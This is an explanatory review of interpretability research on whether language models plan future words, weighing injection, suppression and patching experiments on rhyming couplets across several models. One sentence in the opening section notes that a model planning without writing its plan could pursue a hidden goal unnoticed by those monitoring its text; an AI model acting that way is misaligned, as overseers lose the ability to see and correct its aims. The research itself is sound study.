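# Do injected or suppressed planning features show that a language model plans, or only that its output can be biased?

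## Planning a word ahead, and the rival explanations

Language models write text one piece at a time, and at each step they compute probabilities for only the next piece. Whether they also choose later words in advance is an open question in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Rhyming verse has become the usual test case, because a rhyme constrains how a line ends before the line begins.

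In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their company, Anthropic, with the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued: "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model may have written "His hunger was like a starving" without representing an ending in advance, then used the first line to choose a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Alternatively, a representation of "rabbit" may have already been active at the line break and caused the model to write "like a starving". Both processes produce the same couplet, so reading it can't show which one occurred.

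Lindsey and colleagues expected the first answer. They found instead that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and when they altered those features, the model ended its line on a different word, sometimes with different words leading up to it. They took this as evidence of planning. The sceptical reading is that a strong enough push on a model's internals will change its output whether or not the model had a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that it matters in practice which reading is right, because a model that plans without writing its plan down could pursue a hidden goal without the people who monitor its text noticing.

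### What the interventions act on

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, often the most likely, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers at each token's position, and a stack of layers updates that list one after another. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Each layer adds its result to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer has two parts. The MLP, a block of artificial neurons, works within a single position, while attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the final residual stream at the latest position alone. Anything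 stored at the line break can therefore affect "rabbit" several words later only if attention carries it to a later position, or if it has already changed the words written in between.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that avoids this problem by learning to reproduce an MLP's output from its input through a much wider layer in which nearly every entry is zero. It turns the MLP's input h into a sparse list z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where f is a simple activation function, and rebuilds the output as W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the vocabulary items that its direction promotes. Hanna and Ameisen used 163,840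 features per layer in the open Qwen-3 models, and Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. In the other poems, either the transcoder missed the features or the model did not plan.

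Three operations recur in the experiments:

- Injection, also called steering, adds a feature's direction, or some other direction, to the model's activations at a chosen position and strength. The model then writes on from the altered state, and the researcher compares the result with what it writes when left alone.
- Suppression sets an active feature to zero, or to a negative multiple of its natural value. The negative multiple goes further than removal, because it pushes the model away from whatever the feature promotes.
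- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation that the same model produced on another input. The new activation is therefore one that the model does reach by itself, though perhaps never in that surrounding text.

Injection and suppression are the same arithmetic. The researcher changes z to some z′ and adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output.

A "planning feature" is an ordinary feature that represents a word. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, and Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that the features they call planning features seem simply to represent the word. The name reflects a claim that the feature is active before the model writes the word and guides the text toward it, but the name itself cannot establish that role.

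### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions on an internal representation of a word or concept t. For forward planning, the representation must cause the model to output t later than the next token, at position n + k for an input of n tokens, with k greater than 1. For backward planning, it must also cause the model to output a context that licenses t. In the couplet, a "rabbit" representation at the line break would have to cause the model to write "rabbit" at the end of the line and, before it, wording that makes "rabbit" fit, such as "like a starving".

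One of their examples shows why the second condition matters. A model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may well have a representation of Austin active on the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, in which case the forward condition holds. But "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was, so the Austin representation almost certainly did not help produce "is", and the backward condition fails.

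Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms but define them slightly differently. In forward planning, a model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens before the goal. Only a third term, successful planning, requires the representations to causally contribute to the goal tokens, and it also requires the tokens in between to make the goal likelier. This last requirement is easier to measure than "licenses", because one can remove the final word and check how often a model supplies it again. It is also more permissive, because the goal may be a rhyme family, such as all the words in "-ight", and the words in between need only raise its odds.

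A third version, from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turns a definition of planning into a procedure. They look for a feature whose direction promotes a future token, subtract that direction at an early position and let the model continue. They count the feature as planning if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the future token disappears. These changes are weaker evidence than signs that the model was preparing for the future token, because a crude disturbance also changes words. Some of their steered outputs passed all three checks but were nonsense, and they labeled these "can't say".

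### Decoding a future word is not enough

In much of the earlier work, researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict what the model would write later, and some treated success as a sign of planning. A probe's success meets neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since both concern what a representation causes. It could satisfy the first of Maar and colleagues' definitions, which concerns only encoding, but not their definition of successful planning.

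Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the objection with a trivial model that always outputs the same token, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict either model's output many steps ahead, but nobody would say that either plans.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, give two reasons why an activation might carry information about later text. Under pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but is useful for later ones. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the next token also happen to serve later tokens, so the activation carries information about later text even though the model did not prepare for it. Their experiments with the small model GPT-2 pointed to breadcrumbs, and they found that pre-caching matters more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features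 in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 2, a linear map that predicts tokens up to five steps ahead relied more on features that help predict the next token than on pre-cached features. This result is for ordinary text, where nothing fixes the end of a sentence in advance, and verse might differ.

In verse, the activation at the line break may contain the rhyme without any planning, because the line break comes right after the rhyming word and attention routinely copies information forward. Ma and Rui (2026) call this passive attention accumulation in *Where's the Plan?*. They distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can find, from a "causally active planning site", where swapping the activation redirects the output. In their tests of three model families, the larger models had planning-compatible representations at the line break, but only one model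 had a causally active planning site there.

Hanna and Ameisen directly tested whether models use the information that probes can decode. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B across nearly all its layers. Then they replaced the activations on that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and in most cases the animal did not change. The surrounding text gave no sign of preparation either. One continuation, for example, introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many animals. Hanna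 and Ameisen acknowledge that Llama-3 8B responded more than the other models, and that several features may act together. Even so, a probe could predict the animal from that token's activations, while the models hardly seemed to use the information there.

### Planning and bias

Any plan in a language model works by biasing the output. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break can affect the text only by making some later tokens more likely and others less likely. The objection that an injected feature merely biased the output therefore applies to every possible plan as well. The disagreement is about what kind of influence the feature has, and four properties distinguish these kinds.

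Distance is one way to tell planning from output bias. A plan has to affect the output several tokens later, across words that do not themselves mention the target. Distance alone can mislead, though, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. If an intervention directly changes only the first word of a line, the last word may still come out differently because the model is now finishing another sentence.

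Specificity concerns which words the influence favours. A plan for "rabbit" should favour that word over "carrot" and "hare", and a plan for a rhyme should favour words with the right sound, whatever they mean.

Then there is preparation, the backward condition again: the words in between should suit the target better than the words they replaced.

Injection experiments give the weakest evidence for the fourth property, that the unaided model uses the representation. A claim that a model plans is about how it writes when no one interferes, so the representation must be present at its ordinary strength in an ordinary run, and the model must depend on it.

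Some accounts of planning require more than this. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They require that the agent form plans, evaluate their consequences and let them guide its actions, and they look for signs that it avoids or improves bad plans. Hanna and Ameisen also start from a more demanding idea, reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal, before they settle on their two conditions. The evidence from the rabbit couplet does not meet that standard. Two candidate words were active at once, which is a precondition for weighing them, but no one has shown that the model compares where each would lead. Maar and colleagues use the modest sense of planning. In response to the argument that a system which spends constant time on each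 token cannot reason in a principled way, they say that people also have limited planning abilities yet plan ahead when they speak.

### The rivals

An altered line could have four explanations other than planning, and each fails to count as planning for a different reason.

Improvisation means that the model picks the rhyme only when it has to write it. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which responded with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no set of features met their criteria for planning it. They found features for speech sounds and for compulsion (from "had to grab"), and the features that promote "habit" had a causal effect only at the last step. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar mechanism in larger Qwen-3 models, where features that mark the approach of a line's end direct attention to the end of the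 first line to retrieve the rhyme. An improvising model therefore depends on the first line's last word, so altering the rhyme sound there will change the ending of the next line even without a plan. The effect of an intervention far from the final word is evidence of planning only if the intervention acts on something other than what the model later attends to.

The most literal sceptical reading is next-token bias, in which the injected direction promotes a word and the model writes it immediately. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected a feature for "around" into Gemma 2 2B at the line break before the final line of a poem, and "around" became the first word of that line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which starts with the injected word but still ends on the poem's own rhyme.

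Topic bias is a broader effect, in which a feature for "rabbit" might raise the odds of every word related to rabbits, for as long as attention can reach it, without any tendency to put one particular word at the end of the line. A line about rabbits is quite likely to mention one, and nouns often come last, so this bias will sometimes produce a line that ends in "rabbit" without a plan. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" into a poem about rain, one of the lines they print ends "like a timid hare". On its own, that line fits a bias towards small furry animals at least as well as a plan for one word.

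In induced planning, an injected word causes the model to prepare for that word and write towards it. This would show that the model can turn a represented target into suitable wording, but not that it sets itself such targets. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards chosen words in the middle of plain children's stories, and the larger models sometimes built whole phrases, such as "in the night", around the word, though nothing in the stories called for it. Of the four rival explanations, this one is closest to the claim that the model plans. Under it, the injected representation meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but the unaided model had no such representation.

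The explanations predict different things, provided that an experiment records more than the last word.

| Explanation | Where an intervention takes effect | Words in between | Final word | Suppression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | At an early position that holds the target, several words ahead | Change so as to lead to the new target | The particular word or rhyme injected | The line ends on another candidate, and the words before it change to suit |
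| Improvisation | Just before the final word, or at the first line's rhyming word | Stay much as they were | Changes only if the intervention reaches the moment of choice or the rhyme sound | At the line break, nothing; just before the end, another word that fits the line so far |
| Next-token bias | At any position, but only on the token that follows | The injected word comes first, and the rest carries on from it | Keeps the original rhyme, unless the intervention falls right before it | At most the next token changes |
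| Topic bias | At many positions, with no special site | Related words turn up throughout | Any word from the same field | Related words become rarer, and the final word may go with them |
| Induced planning | At an early position, as with planning | Change so as to lead to the injected target | The particular word injected | No effect, because the model held no such target |

The final word alone does little to distinguish the explanations. Planning and induced planning predict the same word, and topic bias sometimes predicts it too. Only the last column, where the experimenter removes what the model had and supplies no target, can separate planning from induced planning. Suppression also helps test topic bias, through the replacement word. When the rabbit features were suppressed, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "habit", which sounds like "rabbit" but has little to do with it in meaning. Topic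 bias doesn't explain that choice, because weakening everything related to rabbits gives the model no reason to favor "habit".

More than one row can apply at once. A single strong injection can set the next word and also influence the topic of the line, and a model that improvises on one input may plan on another. Nainani and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 60 short programming tasks and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule for which tasks fell into which group. A result from one couplet is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same model.

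## Suppression and injection: necessity and sufficiency

Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" features by working backwards from the word itself, using an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the features that raised or lowered the probability of one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It keeps the attention patterns that the real model produced on the prompt. It also adds back any difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output as an error term, so that the replacement model's output exactly matches the real model's on that prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, one feature's direct effect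 on another is its activation times a weight. Each feature's input is therefore a sum, and a researcher can follow the largest terms back from the output to the prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues used the graph to trace "rabbit", at the end of the couplet, back to the line break. Features on the token "it", at the end of "grab it", fed features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", and these fed features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token. The features for these candidate words then fed features several words later that promote writing "rabbit" as the next token.

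The graph describes the stand-in, which can produce the same output as the real model while computing it differently. The outputs can also differ when nothing corrects the transcoder's errors. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained picked the same next token as the real model on about half of a set of prompts from which they had removed the easy cases. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", because they come from the minority of prompts on which the graphs worked well. The couplet is one of these cases. The team treated its graph as a hypothesis and, after deciding how to label and group the features, tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

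### What they changed at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed features for planned words and rhymes at the line break, injected others there, and measured the probability of the last word. They kept the rest of the line as the model had originally written it, and let the model rewrite the whole line only in a separate experiment. Because the words in between ("His hunger was like a starving") were fixed, they can't have caused a change in the last word, so attention must have carried the effect from the line break.

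When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the last word changed to "habit", the other candidate in the graph. When they suppressed both words and injected a "green" feature from another poem, a different last word became likely, but only if they intervened at the line break. They conclude that the features at the line break strongly influence the final word.

How much this confirms depends on a technique called constrained patching. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to choose a range of layers in which to alter it. Within that range, Ameisen and colleagues change only the feature's contribution and hold the rest of each MLP's output at its original value, so nothing inside the range can react to the change. After the range, the model computes normally again.

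In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features on the word "Analytics" affect the output mostly through later features, such as "say DAG", in layer 13 and beyond. Patching the "Analytics" features in the layers before 13 lets those later features respond. Extending the patch far past layer 13 changes the output less, because the patch then holds fixed the later features that would have carried the effect.

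Some results are therefore true by construction. Lindsey and colleagues point out that effects on features inside the range must agree with the direct effects in the graph, so measuring them only repeats the graph's calculations. Predictions about later features can fail, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect or because the multi-step path doesn't exist in the real model. For that reason they give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as from "rabbit" to "habit".

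### Needed and enough

Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break tests whether the model needs the feature to end the line as it does. Injecting a feature tests whether it is enough to produce an ending the model would not otherwise have written. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits both conclusions to the cases tested. Ablation, or removing a feature, suggests that the feature is necessary on those inputs, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in that context.

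Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguished necessity from sufficiency before the work on verse, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They consider a clean prompt, on which a model shows some behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the model needs the original ones. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an output needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough, noising only one doesn't break the output, and denoising either one restores it.

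Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, turned the two questions into measurements. They pair an input c₁ that shows a behaviour with a matched input c₀ that doesn't, and record the feature's natural values on them, Z₁ and Z₀. Y(c, z) is the strength of the behaviour on input c when the feature has value z, and Δ is the average natural difference between the two inputs. Then

ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

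ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

If ρ_install is 1, putting the natural value into the other input reproduces the whole behaviour on average. If ρ_remove is 1, removing that value eliminates the whole difference.

A small invented model shows how one feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the model gives each candidate a score when it reaches the end of the carrot couplet and writes the word with the highest score:

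rabbit = N_r + 1, habit = 0.5, green = N_g

N_r and N_g are the strengths of the "rabbit" and "green" features at the line break. The constants 1 and 0.5 come from the model attending to "grab it" at the last moment. In an ordinary run, N_r is 1 and N_g is 0.

| Intervention at the line break | rabbit | habit | green | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | rabbit |
| "Rabbit" feature set to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | rabbit |
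| "Rabbit" feature set to −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | habit |
| "Green" feature injected at 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | rabbit |
| "Rabbit" set to −1 and "green" injected at 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | green |

Removing the "rabbit" feature in the carrot couplet doesn't change the output, because looking back at the rhyme is enough. On a line with no rhyme to look back to, where an ordinary word scores 0.5, injecting "rabbit" at 1 makes the same model write "rabbit". The feature is sufficient on that line but not necessary in the carrot couplet.

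Setting the feature to −1 makes the model write "habit", but this doesn't prove that the model relied on "rabbit", since setting the feature to zero made no difference. The ending changed because the negative value pushed the model away from "rabbit", which doesn't happen in an ordinary run. A model whose "rabbit" feature was inactive at the line break would also write "habit" if the feature were forced to −1.

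Real models also show this split. Che and Li studied how models decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people, films or places. In each model, they took the average difference between activations on known and unknown names and used it as a direction to edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the natural value along this direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, installing it had a weak effect and removing it had a stronger one. A researcher who ran only one of these tests on either model would get the wrong impression.

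### When suppression finds nothing

Language models often keep working after a researcher removes a part that mattered. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when an attention layer is missing during factual recall, later ones compensate for part of the lost effect. Earlier work on the small model GPT-2 had found "backup heads", attention heads that take over when the usual heads are gone. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the replacement recovers about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a part that contributes X to a word's score would seem to contribute only 0.3X when ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in heads of the model Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training data, and also found it in models of other sizes and families. Ablating a head still usually left a small but noticeable change.

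A small effect of suppression is therefore ambiguous, and some recent methods try to resolve this by looking for the components that take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) removes the main components first, then ranks the remaining ones by how much more harm removing them causes than it did before. The ranking agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 held-out cases.

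Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backup components take over after an ablation. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually and measured the contributions of later components. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal falls below some level, and then rise. Most contributions instead followed a straight line, E(λ) = own + γλ, where λ is the amount of the original signal still present, own is the contribution when that signal is absent, and γ is a fixed coefficient. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, and negative for 52 of those. They call these 52 counterweights, because in an ordinary run they oppose the verdict. When the signal shrinks,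 their opposition shrinks too, which looks like repair.

Their scale also shows how far a negative clamp moves a feature. A dose of 1 is the component's natural value, and a dose of −1 is its value on a contrasting prompt. If a "rabbit" feature is absent from the contrasting prompt, setting it to zero is a dose of −1, and setting it to the opposite of its natural value is a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response only for doses between −1 and 1, and found that responses level off beyond that range. Ameisen and colleagues routinely set features to the opposite of their natural value, and connect this choice with variance that the transcoder leaves unexplained. There is a case for this, since zeroing a feature leaves behind whatever part of "rabbit" the transcoder failed to capture. But the test then measures the effect of pushing the model away from "rabbit", when the aim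 was to measure the effect of removing it.

In verse, the model hardly needs a special backup for planning, because the rhyme sound remains at the end of the first line and attention can fetch it at any time. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, reports a similar effect outside poetry. That model attended to the same information at several tokens, so a behaviour that the researchers removed at one position came back from another. If suppressing "rabbit" at the line break had changed nothing, Claude 3.5 Haiku could have been improvising, or planning but able to improvise as a fallback. Distinguishing these would require suppressing the feature and also blocking attention to "grab it".

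Constrained patching biases the test in the opposite direction, toward finding the feature necessary, because nothing inside the patched layers can compensate. In the experiments of Ameisen and colleagues, attention patterns also stay as they were in the undisturbed run, so a backup that depends on attending to different positions can't act. Suppression under these constraints addresses the fair but narrower question of whether the model needs the feature when much of the rest of it can't adapt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that a claim of necessity has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what stays fixed.

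### When suppression finds too much

Suppression may also change the text merely by disturbing the model. The criteria of Nainani and colleagues are a useful test case because their only causal check is suppression. The researchers subtract the directions of about 50 features that promote the same future token, all at once, and try a range of strengths.

One programming task is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the count of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B writes the correct formula, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. A feature that promotes "2" is already active on the word "find" in the instructions. Subtracting this feature makes the model write a recursive version instead, which fails the tests. This may show that the model was preparing for the "2" in (n+2), or only that the subtraction disrupted its computation.

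The base model, which has not been instruction-tuned, gets the formula wrong on the same task. It has active features for both the "-" in its incorrect version and the "2" in the correct one. When the researchers suppressed the "-" features, the base model wrote the correct formula. Random disturbance rarely repairs a program, so this result is harder to explain as damage. It suggests that the "-" features were steering the model toward the wrong ending, although it comes from a single task.

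In other cases, suppression clearly damaged the output. Subtracting features for an opening bracket at a coefficient of −100 made the model repeat "the" over and over, and subtracting features for "for" at −80 produced a line of code with broken syntax. The researchers suggest that a threshold on repetition, or on how improbable the text is, could filter out such cases automatically.

Their pipeline may also miss plans. It counts a feature as improvising if the feature matters only just before the word in question, but a model that plans and can recover from losing its plan would produce the same result. The pipeline also starts with features that influence the next token, so it would never test a plan that doesn't affect that token. Recovery could therefore inflate their count of improvising tasks, while strong subtraction could inflate their count of planning tasks.

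In the carrot couplet, the replacement word is evidence against collateral damage, as it was against topic bias, because a general disturbance would not be expected to favour "habit", the graph's other candidate. But in the invented model, pushing the feature below zero can produce the second choice even when the model could have reached "rabbit" without that feature, so the result does not show that the feature was necessary.

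### When injection is enough

Injection avoids the problem of backups because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several. *Many Are My Names* prefers steering to ablation for this reason, but acknowledges that steering puts the model in states it would not otherwise reach. With injection, however, the experimenter supplies the cause, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an injected feature may bypass the computation that would normally have produced it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku ends on "green" after an injection, the injection could therefore have induced the planning.

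Che and Li studied a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that can drive refusal but accounts for little of the model's refusal at the values the feature naturally takes. The feature is more active on unknown names, and a strong push along it makes the model refuse nearly every question about them. Che and Li copied the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one. This reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference in refusals.

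An injection can even work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when a patched direction combines two components. One differs between two inputs but affects nothing downstream. The other affects the output but stays the same across ordinary inputs. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first to change the second, so the output changes as if the researcher had found the variable the model uses. This illusion arises in activations inside an MLP, and Che and Li note that edits to the residual stream are less exposed to it. Transcoder features write to the MLP's output, so the illusion doesn't carry over directly, but injecting them still risks activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

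In the couplet experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed and injected different features. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", which bears on whether the model needs features it had activated, but injected "green", which bears on whether a feature it had not activated is enough. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the general result as a theorem. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, the effect of ablating it depends on its activation in the current input, and neither effect bounds the other. "Green" is inactive in the carrot couplet but strongly active in a poem about green things, so injecting it could have a large effect where removing it can have none. Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" into other poems, which does test the feature they had suppressed, but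 in texts where it had not been active.

### Both at once

Running suppression and injection together hides which one changed the output. In the last row of the invented model, the ending becomes "green", although injecting "green" at that strength does not change it by itself. The combined result would look the same if the injection were strong enough to produce "green" alone, or if the model had no "rabbit" feature and the experimenter had forced one to a negative value.

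Jacopin measured the share of each half in small open models. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, and the intervention raised the probability of a word from another rhyme group. In three setups he ran the injection again without the suppression and compared the factor by which the target word's probability rose:

| Model and the poem's own rhyme | Both halves | Injection alone | Share of the factor |
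|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, "-teen" | 49.5× | 47.5× | 96% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "-ation" | 5.4× | 1.83× | about a third |
| Qwen3 1.7B, "-teen" | 16.4× | 1.21× | about a fourteenth |

A factor of 1 means no change, so these shares overstate the injection's contribution. Measured as gain over the starting probability, injection alone produced 96%, 19% and a little over 1% of the combined effect. In the last setup, nearly all of the effect depended on suppression. Jacopin concludes that, as a general rule, researchers can't drop either injection or suppression. But the target's probability never passed a few in a million in any of the three setups, far too little to change any text the model would write.

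"Suppression" was the wrong word for the second half of the intervention. Jacopin found that, in all seven of his setups, the features he meant to suppress were inactive at the position where the intervention worked. He had clamped them to a fixed negative strength, which on an inactive feature removes nothing and adds the reverse of the feature's direction. Both halves were therefore injections, one toward the new word and one away from the old rhyme. If he had instead multiplied each feature's natural value, the inactive features would have stayed at zero.

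He also ran all four combinations in a setting closer to the original, where the prompt ends at a line break and the model writes the whole next line. The counts below are from 720 lines per condition for Gemma 2 2B and 540 for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Intervention at the line break | Gemma: injected word opens the line | Gemma: line keeps the poem's rhyme | Llama: injected word opens the line | Llama: line keeps the poem's rhyme |
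|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 220 | 1 | 61 |
| Suppression alone | 0 | 217 | 3 | 41 |
| Injection alone | 638 | 164 | 478 | 71 |
| Both | 703 | 188 | 470 | 70 |

Injection accounts for almost all of the effect here, which is to put the injected word at the start of the line. Suppression alone had almost no effect on Gemma's rhymes, and the drop in Llama's, from 61 to 41, isn't significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons Jacopin ran. The fall in Gemma under injection alone is still significant after that correction, but the direction of the effect varied between the four prompts. Since the suppressed features were also inactive in these two models, the second row can't show whether removing a plan would have changed their output. It shows that steering away from the old rhyme at the line break had little effect on that rhyme.

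Only one setup had features to suppress. In Qwen3 1.7B, two features for the poem's own rhyme, "-ation", were weakly active on line breaks. Jacopin clamped them there at eight strengths while injecting the new word, but the new word's probability did not change. This was a single prompt in a model that hardly responded to any intervention, so it is weak evidence against the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

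Hanna and Ameisen tested suppression and injection separately when they studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". Suppressing the planning features hurt performance and boosting them helped, almost entirely in cases that called for "an". Lindsey and colleagues did both at once in the "green" experiment, so the published result doesn't show how much each contributed. Jacopin notes that they give no strength for either. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed "rabbit" alone, which is more informative. The "rabbit" features were active at the line break in a normal run, and when they were suppressed, the model switched to "habit" even though the researchers injected no new word. This is the couplet's most direct evidence that the model relied on a word it had not yet written, and it would be stronger if "habit" also appeared with the features set to zero.

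## Injections at different positions in the text

If an injection only biases the next token, it should work best just before the target word, but if the model plans, changes several words earlier should also affect the ending. Researchers test this with a position sweep, in which they apply the same intervention at the same strength to one token at a time and record how likely the new ending becomes.

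Position matters because an injected direction can reach the output by two routes. Call the direction d, the token where the researcher adds it i, and the latest token, from which the model computes the next word, n. The model scores each vocabulary item t by comparing the final residual stream at n with an output direction u_t. When i is n, the injection is already in the right place, and the score changes by roughly

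Δscore(t) = u_t · d

When i comes earlier, attention has to carry the injection across:

Δscore(t) = Σ_h a_h(n, i) (u_t · W_h d)

Here a_h(n, i) is the weight that attention head h at position n gives to position i, and W_h is the matrix the head applies to what it copies. Both formulas are rough because they ignore how other layers react. At the last token, injecting any direction that points toward a word raises the odds of that word, whether or not the model plans. At an earlier token, injecting the same direction raises those odds only if later heads attend to that token and pass on something that favours the word.

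### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues tested an intervention at each token of the carrot couplet in turn. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected a "green" feature, and measured the probability of a different last word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline token.

This result counts against next-token bias. A direct push toward "green" should have worked best at "starving", the token just before the ending, but the intervention had no effect there. In the attribution graph, the "rabbit" features at the line break are separate from the features at the last token that make the model say the word. The "green" feature, a planning feature from another poem, seems to resemble the "rabbit" features at the line break, which may explain why it had no effect at "starving". The sweep also counts against topic bias, which should work from any token that attention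 can reach.

The sweep moved the suppression of "rabbit" and "habit" along with the injection of "green", which may exaggerate how special the line break is. Lindsey and colleagues report that the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline token. If they suppressed these features with a negative multiple of the natural value, as in their other experiments, the suppression had no effect at any other token. In that case, "green" competed with "rabbit" and "habit" at full strength everywhere except the line break. The injection might have failed at the other tokens only because "green" alone can't override an unsuppressed "rabbit", as in the invented model above. One could test this by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break in every run and moving only the "green" injection.

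### Small open models

Jacopin looked for the same pattern in four models that anyone can download, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models. He tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. He split the Haiku finding into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because the one effective position could be right next to the rhyme word.

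He had no attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he couldn't trace a rhyme word back to its causes as Lindsey and colleagues had. He compared every feature's output direction with every item in the vocabulary, kept the features that pointed most strongly at an ordinary English word, and sorted those words into rhyme groups with a pronouncing dictionary. This left 287 of the 426,000 features in a Gemma transcoder.

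His main prompts are four-line poems that stop just before the final rhyme word. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", so the expected rhyme is "-out". He clamped the "-out" features to a negative value and added a feature for "around", repeating this at each token in turn. On Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed near five in a hundred million at almost every token but jumped to 0.48 at the final one. Llama showed the same pattern, with a peak of 0.85. Four of the five Qwen3 setups also peaked at the final token and the fifth peaked one token earlier, but none of those peaks reached 1%.

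A larger set of sweeps covered 444 pairs of a poem and an injected word, on Gemma with two transcoders and on Llama. In 247 of them, injecting at the best position made the word's probability more than ten times its median across positions, and that position was always the final token of the prompt. In all 444 sweeps, injecting at a line break gave at most 3.3 times the median probability.

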